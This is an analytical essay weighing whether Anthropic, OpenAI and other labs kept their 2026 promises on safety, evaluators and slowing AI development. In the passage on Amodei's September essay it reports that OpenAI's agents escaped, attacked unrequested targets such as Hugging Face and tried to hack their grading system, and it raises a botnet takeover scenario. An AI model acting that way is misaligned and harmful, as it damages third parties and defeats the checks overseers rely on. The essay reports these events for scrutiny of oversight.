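Anthropic's changes look less balanced when weighed by importance. Most of the commitments it tightened concerned what it publishes and who reviews it, while those it loosened included the conditions under which it must stop. Disclosure takes staff time and causes some embarrassment, but a pause could leave a company behind its competitors.

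### Promises that Anthropic kept

Anthropic kept some expensive commitments under its old policy. The policy required ASL-3 safeguards once the company couldn't rule out the danger, and Anthropic put them in place in May 2025. This is good evidence that the rules constrained the company while they were in force.

Anthropic has also kept smaller promises. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. It compared the system with the results of its programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses, and declared its goal for the system met on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and graded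 the result, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

By November the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei had promised that autumn. These outsiders could eventually make such grading unnecessary.

### The threshold that came due

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required any model that could cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress to have, at a minimum, security good enough to stop foreign governments from stealing it. Version 3.0 turned this requirement into a recommendation for the industry.

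On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its new threshold for accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, and the older rule, which applied to individual models, might not have taken effect that week. But it was close to taking effect at a time when Anthropic's new policy required much less.

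Anthropic's explanation that it learned from experience accounts for only part of this. It did learn that tests give ambiguous results, and it gave evidence for that. But it already knew the safeguards could be difficult. When it announced the 2023 policy, it warned that the fourth level might depend on "unsolved research problems", and the policy promised a pause in that situation. The political change in Washington made the promise harder to keep but did not reduce the danger.

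In July Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet by ruling out acceleration from AI that merely offset a slowdown elsewhere. Four months later it still said it had met the threshold, so it didn't use the new wording to avoid admitting this. It was under some pressure to say so, since METR had published its doubts five days earlier and investors could sue over an omission. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presented his company's recent steps as voluntary, so Anthropic could end the pause whenever it chose.

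## Whether labs slowed down after saying they should

Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, and several rivals agreed within hours. Anthropic announced its pause eleven weeks later. The statements are dated, so outsiders can compare them with what each company did next. By early December the comparison covered less than three months, which is too short to show whether a company would keep honoring a difficult promise, though long enough to check whether it had kept an easy one.

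### A petition for the means to slow down

The staff petition *Pacing the Frontier* came out on July 28. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reports 1,224 signatures a day later, while the petition itself shows 1,171. A count he quotes found 546 names from Anthropic (9.8% of the employees LinkedIn listed there), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%). He noticed that xAI was missing.

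The petition's signatories wanted tools for slowing AI down but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so companies could easily support it without changing anything. OpenAI endorsed it, writing that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Anthropic also endorsed it, and Amodei signed.

Some signatories added blunter comments. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. His colleague Micah Carroll expected new models every couple of weeks, each raising the stakes of misuse or misalignment, and worried that precautions would fall behind. They were describing their own work, so their comments are better evidence of fear inside the labs than the companies' endorsements are.

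Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, thought the petition was still too soft. He complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, while signatories could privately mean the end of humanity. A company can endorse such wording without saying which danger would lead it to slow down.

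### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI threatened humanity. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, credits the resignation with bringing the safety debate into public view, amid a surge of outrage from the public and Congress. An employee who didn't believe the warning would have had little reason to quit, so the resignation is good evidence that Coxon believed it, though it can't show that he was right.

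Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. Berkowitz thought it wasn't necessarily a direct response to Coxon. Amodei gave two reasons. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had escaped that summer. They had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

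He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that researchers can learn much from current models. If slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, he wrote, and they used the time well, they could greatly reduce the risk.

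Readers can measure later steps against that estimate. But Amodei also limited what he was asking for. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he had already accepted that American labs can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

### What each leader promised

Musk wrote "Dario is right" the same day, and Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. The table lists commitments separately from statements of approval.

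| | What he promised for his own company | What he supported without a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Limits on the pace of AI among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments |
| Altman | Access for outside evaluators | A slower frontier, and federal safety standards |
| Musk | Nothing reported | Amodei's call to action |
| Hassabis | Nothing reported | Amodei's call for a slower pace |

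Neither promise was about speed. Evaluators can report whether a lab is keeping to a limit, but a lab that gives them access without setting a limit can develop AI as fast as before. Amodei had not made a pacing commitment when he called evaluators the key to verifying any such commitment.

Musk had a commercial reason to be friendly to Anthropic, which is a major customer for his data centres. But a slower Anthropic might rent less from him, so his approval could have cost him money.

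Altman went further than Musk in saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. But the law doesn't stop a lab from slowing down alone, and Altman's remark makes it harder for OpenAI to use the law as an excuse.

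Critics saw the essay as a bid for market position. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei was making a case for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but asked why the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market while its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

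### Self-policing at the White House

The Trump administration didn't want to impose a slowdown. Parekh recalls that Washington dismissed the September warnings as a hoax. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees the whole system. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements.

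Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks wrote that, thanks to Trump's leadership, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If companies were supposed to police themselves, a lab that wanted to slow down did not need to wait for Washington. But it still had to worry about its rivals, and none of the four layers restricted how fast they could go.

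The accord did spread one promise, outside evaluation, from two labs to six companies in 17 days, which supports Amodei's belief that a leading company can get others to raise their standards. To encourage this, he says, he asks recruits who join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Mowshowitz replies that a fast leader also makes the others race harder, even as they copy its safety practices.

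### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic kept its September promise within five weeks. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the evaluation nonprofit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, who received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

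News reports gave different impressions of how free the evaluators were. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic couldn't veto their conclusions, while EconoTimes emphasised that the company could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Both are accurate, since METR can publish its conclusions but Anthropic can remove some of the evidence.

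Gyges (2026) had already argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objected that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, while a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR is also small, and it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit.

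The objection about authority is right, since METR can't stop a training run. The team is also small. LinkedIn listed 5,567 Anthropic employees in July, or more than 900 for each evaluator. But expelling METR would now hurt Anthropic, because people would ask what the evaluators had seen. The company has limited its own freedom to some extent, with moderate drawbacks in staff time, possible leaks and embarrassment.

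OpenAI's matching promise is harder to score. Berkowitz's account of it names no evaluator and gives no date.

### METR's finding that research had sped up

METR published its first large assessment after the new access began on November 5. Its researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

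So Anthropic was speeding up in the same autumn that its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and anyone who took his September essay as a sign that the company had slowed down was mistaken. This doesn't prove that he broke his word, because he had promised access rather than a lower speed, and the assessment described October, only weeks after the essay.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. Anthropic said the material "could accelerate other AI developers". A company would want to withhold such material whether it was worried about the race or protecting trade secrets. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations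 and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

METR separately reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the company had understated how much its research was accelerating. Amodei was blunter in his September essay than the company had been in the report, and wrote of drastically faster progress.

METR's finding that Anthropic had understated a risk is also a better sign of METR's independence than the headline about research moving twice as fast, which might have pleased investors two weeks before a share sale. METR's findings came out days before Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

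### OpenAI's delays and the November releases

OpenAI had slowed down once before Amodei's essay. In August it said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. It was responding to a known failure, having recently learned that its agents could hack outsiders, but the decision still delayed its most important product.

Altman's other restraint was to delay taking OpenAI public. By mid-September the company had said it wouldn't go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, and later that month Altman said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Postponing a share sale doesn't in itself slow model training, but it may have relieved some pressure to hurry, because listed companies have to satisfy shareholders every quarter. Basu also noted reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at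 a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If it could raise that much privately, it gave up less by waiting.

On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI held its developer conference and announced a range of more autonomous products, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The reported decisions came before Altman's September statement, so they don't contradict it, but they give outsiders a reason to want him to keep his promise of evaluators.

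In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The endorsements didn't stop the companies from releasing models as usual, but neither had promised to release fewer, and they had made many of the decisions behind these models before September. Judging whether the labs changed course requires looking at the training they decided to start after the endorsements.

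Anthropic raised $81 billion in a share sale on November 19, which made a delay easier to afford. But the sale also brought in shareholders who might not like a delay, and the company's spending commitments already depended on rapid growth.

### What Anthropic stopped

On November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full passage on the delay, in which he said Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model "from November to January", a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision.

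Anthropic held back other things at the same time. Constantin (2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*) and Parekh describe the terms.

| Step | What Anthropic held back | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | The start of pretraining for its next model | January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | When its classifiers for detecting misuse improve |
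| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research meant to make later ones more capable | 14 days after training |
| Staff transfers | More than 100 people, after dozens in earlier months | No date reported |

Anthropic could still improve and sell the models it had already trained, so this did not halt its AI development. Amodei wrote in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. According to Parekh, Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

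The waiting period, the newest idea, targets recursive self-improvement. Suppose a lab finishes a stronger model every 56 days and immediately uses it to develop the next one. If the lab had to wait 14 days before using each new model this way, and work on the successor stopped in the meantime, the cycle would lengthen to 70 days and the lab would produce models 20% more slowly. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model, so the effect would be smaller. Safety and security teams would be allowed to use the new model immediately, which would give them a short head start over the people trying to improve its capabilities.

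Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. Parekh, citing Reuters, says he proposed 60 to 90 days, which would more than double the length of the cycle in the same example. He asks more of everybody than he will do alone, which fits the view that competition constrains labs, but it also means that Anthropic adopted the less demanding version.

Anthropic paused releases about three weeks after Fable 5.2, when it had a new product to sell, so the pause probably cost it less than it would have a few months later. The pause did delay some launches. It doesn't stop the company from using new models internally, and the danger of runaway research comes from internal use.

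The staff transfers look like a bigger sacrifice. The company moved more than 100 people, only about 2% of the workforce LinkedIn listed in July, but they came from the teams that make models more capable and included several of the most senior leads. A company looking only for good publicity could have moved junior staff, or hired new people for safety work and left its best researchers where they were. Colleagues would also notice if the transfers weren't real.

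Amodei reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The work was useful, but the number also suggests that Anthropic had many unfixed issues while it was already training some of the world's most capable models.

### What six weeks costs

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half that lead. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and six weeks is 12% to 23% of that.

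Suppose the next model would have raised Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion by a fifth. A six-week delay would then cost roughly $1.6 billion in revenue. That is a lot to spend on a gesture, but only about 2% of what the share sale raised.

The delay looks smaller beside the speed METR measured. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a 26-week period and worked at twice its former pace for the other 20, it would still get through 40 weeks' worth of work at the old pace, about one and a half times as much as in the same period a year earlier. The real delay stopped only pretraining, so it probably slowed the company less than in this example. Amodei had warned in September that progress would "still seem fast".

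The delay looks even smaller against his own estimate that safety researchers need an extra year or two. Gaining one year would take nearly nine delays of this length, and gaining two would take more than 17.

It is also unclear whether the delay was a sacrifice. Under StanislavKrym's post, a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the delay were a cover. METR's team is better placed to check. If it can see the schedules from before the decision and how Anthropic used its computers in December, it could say whether a training run due to start in November was actually delayed.

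A third reader, Roger Dearnaley, suggested that Anthropic had less to lose by delaying than before. American labs had made it harder for Chinese companies to train on the outputs of American models, and he thought this had reduced the fear of a Chinese lab catching up. He was guessing at Anthropic's reasoning. If he is right, the company slowed down when it faced less competitive pressure, as the competition argument predicts, and the delay is weaker evidence of how much it would sacrifice with a rival close behind.

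Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, after falling below their $83 offer price the week before. Investors didn't treat the announcement as bad news, although other news may have moved the price. Amodei could hardly have expected such a rise, but he waited until after the share sale, so the announcement couldn't have lowered the price Anthropic received for the shares.

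### How rivals and officials responded

Google moved in the opposite direction, at least in public. Hassabis had endorsed a slower pace in September, but the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, Constantin reported. Amodei wanted a law to limit that process. Google hadn't promised a limit of its own, and it could say that some self-improvement is compatible with pacing, as Amodei also believes.

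Officials were divided by party over AI regulation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Trump had dismissed calls for regulation and most Republicans followed him, while Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, had joined the calls for a bill. Amodei addressed his second essay largely to this new Congress. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists the five principles Amodei proposed: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing.

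The new plan fixes a weakness in his June plan, which would have let the government block a model's release but not its training. Under the November version, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally. Testers could block internal training as well as releases.

Amodei also rejected two protections that would spare Anthropic some state rules and lawsuits. He wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't shield an AI company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care. The first position is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which Nathan Calvin had criticised for overriding state laws. Either the company changed its mind in the autumn or its lobbyists were asking for less than Amodei was.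 The bills it supports in the new Congress, which opens in January, should show which. Anthropic also has to decide that month whether to begin training its next model.
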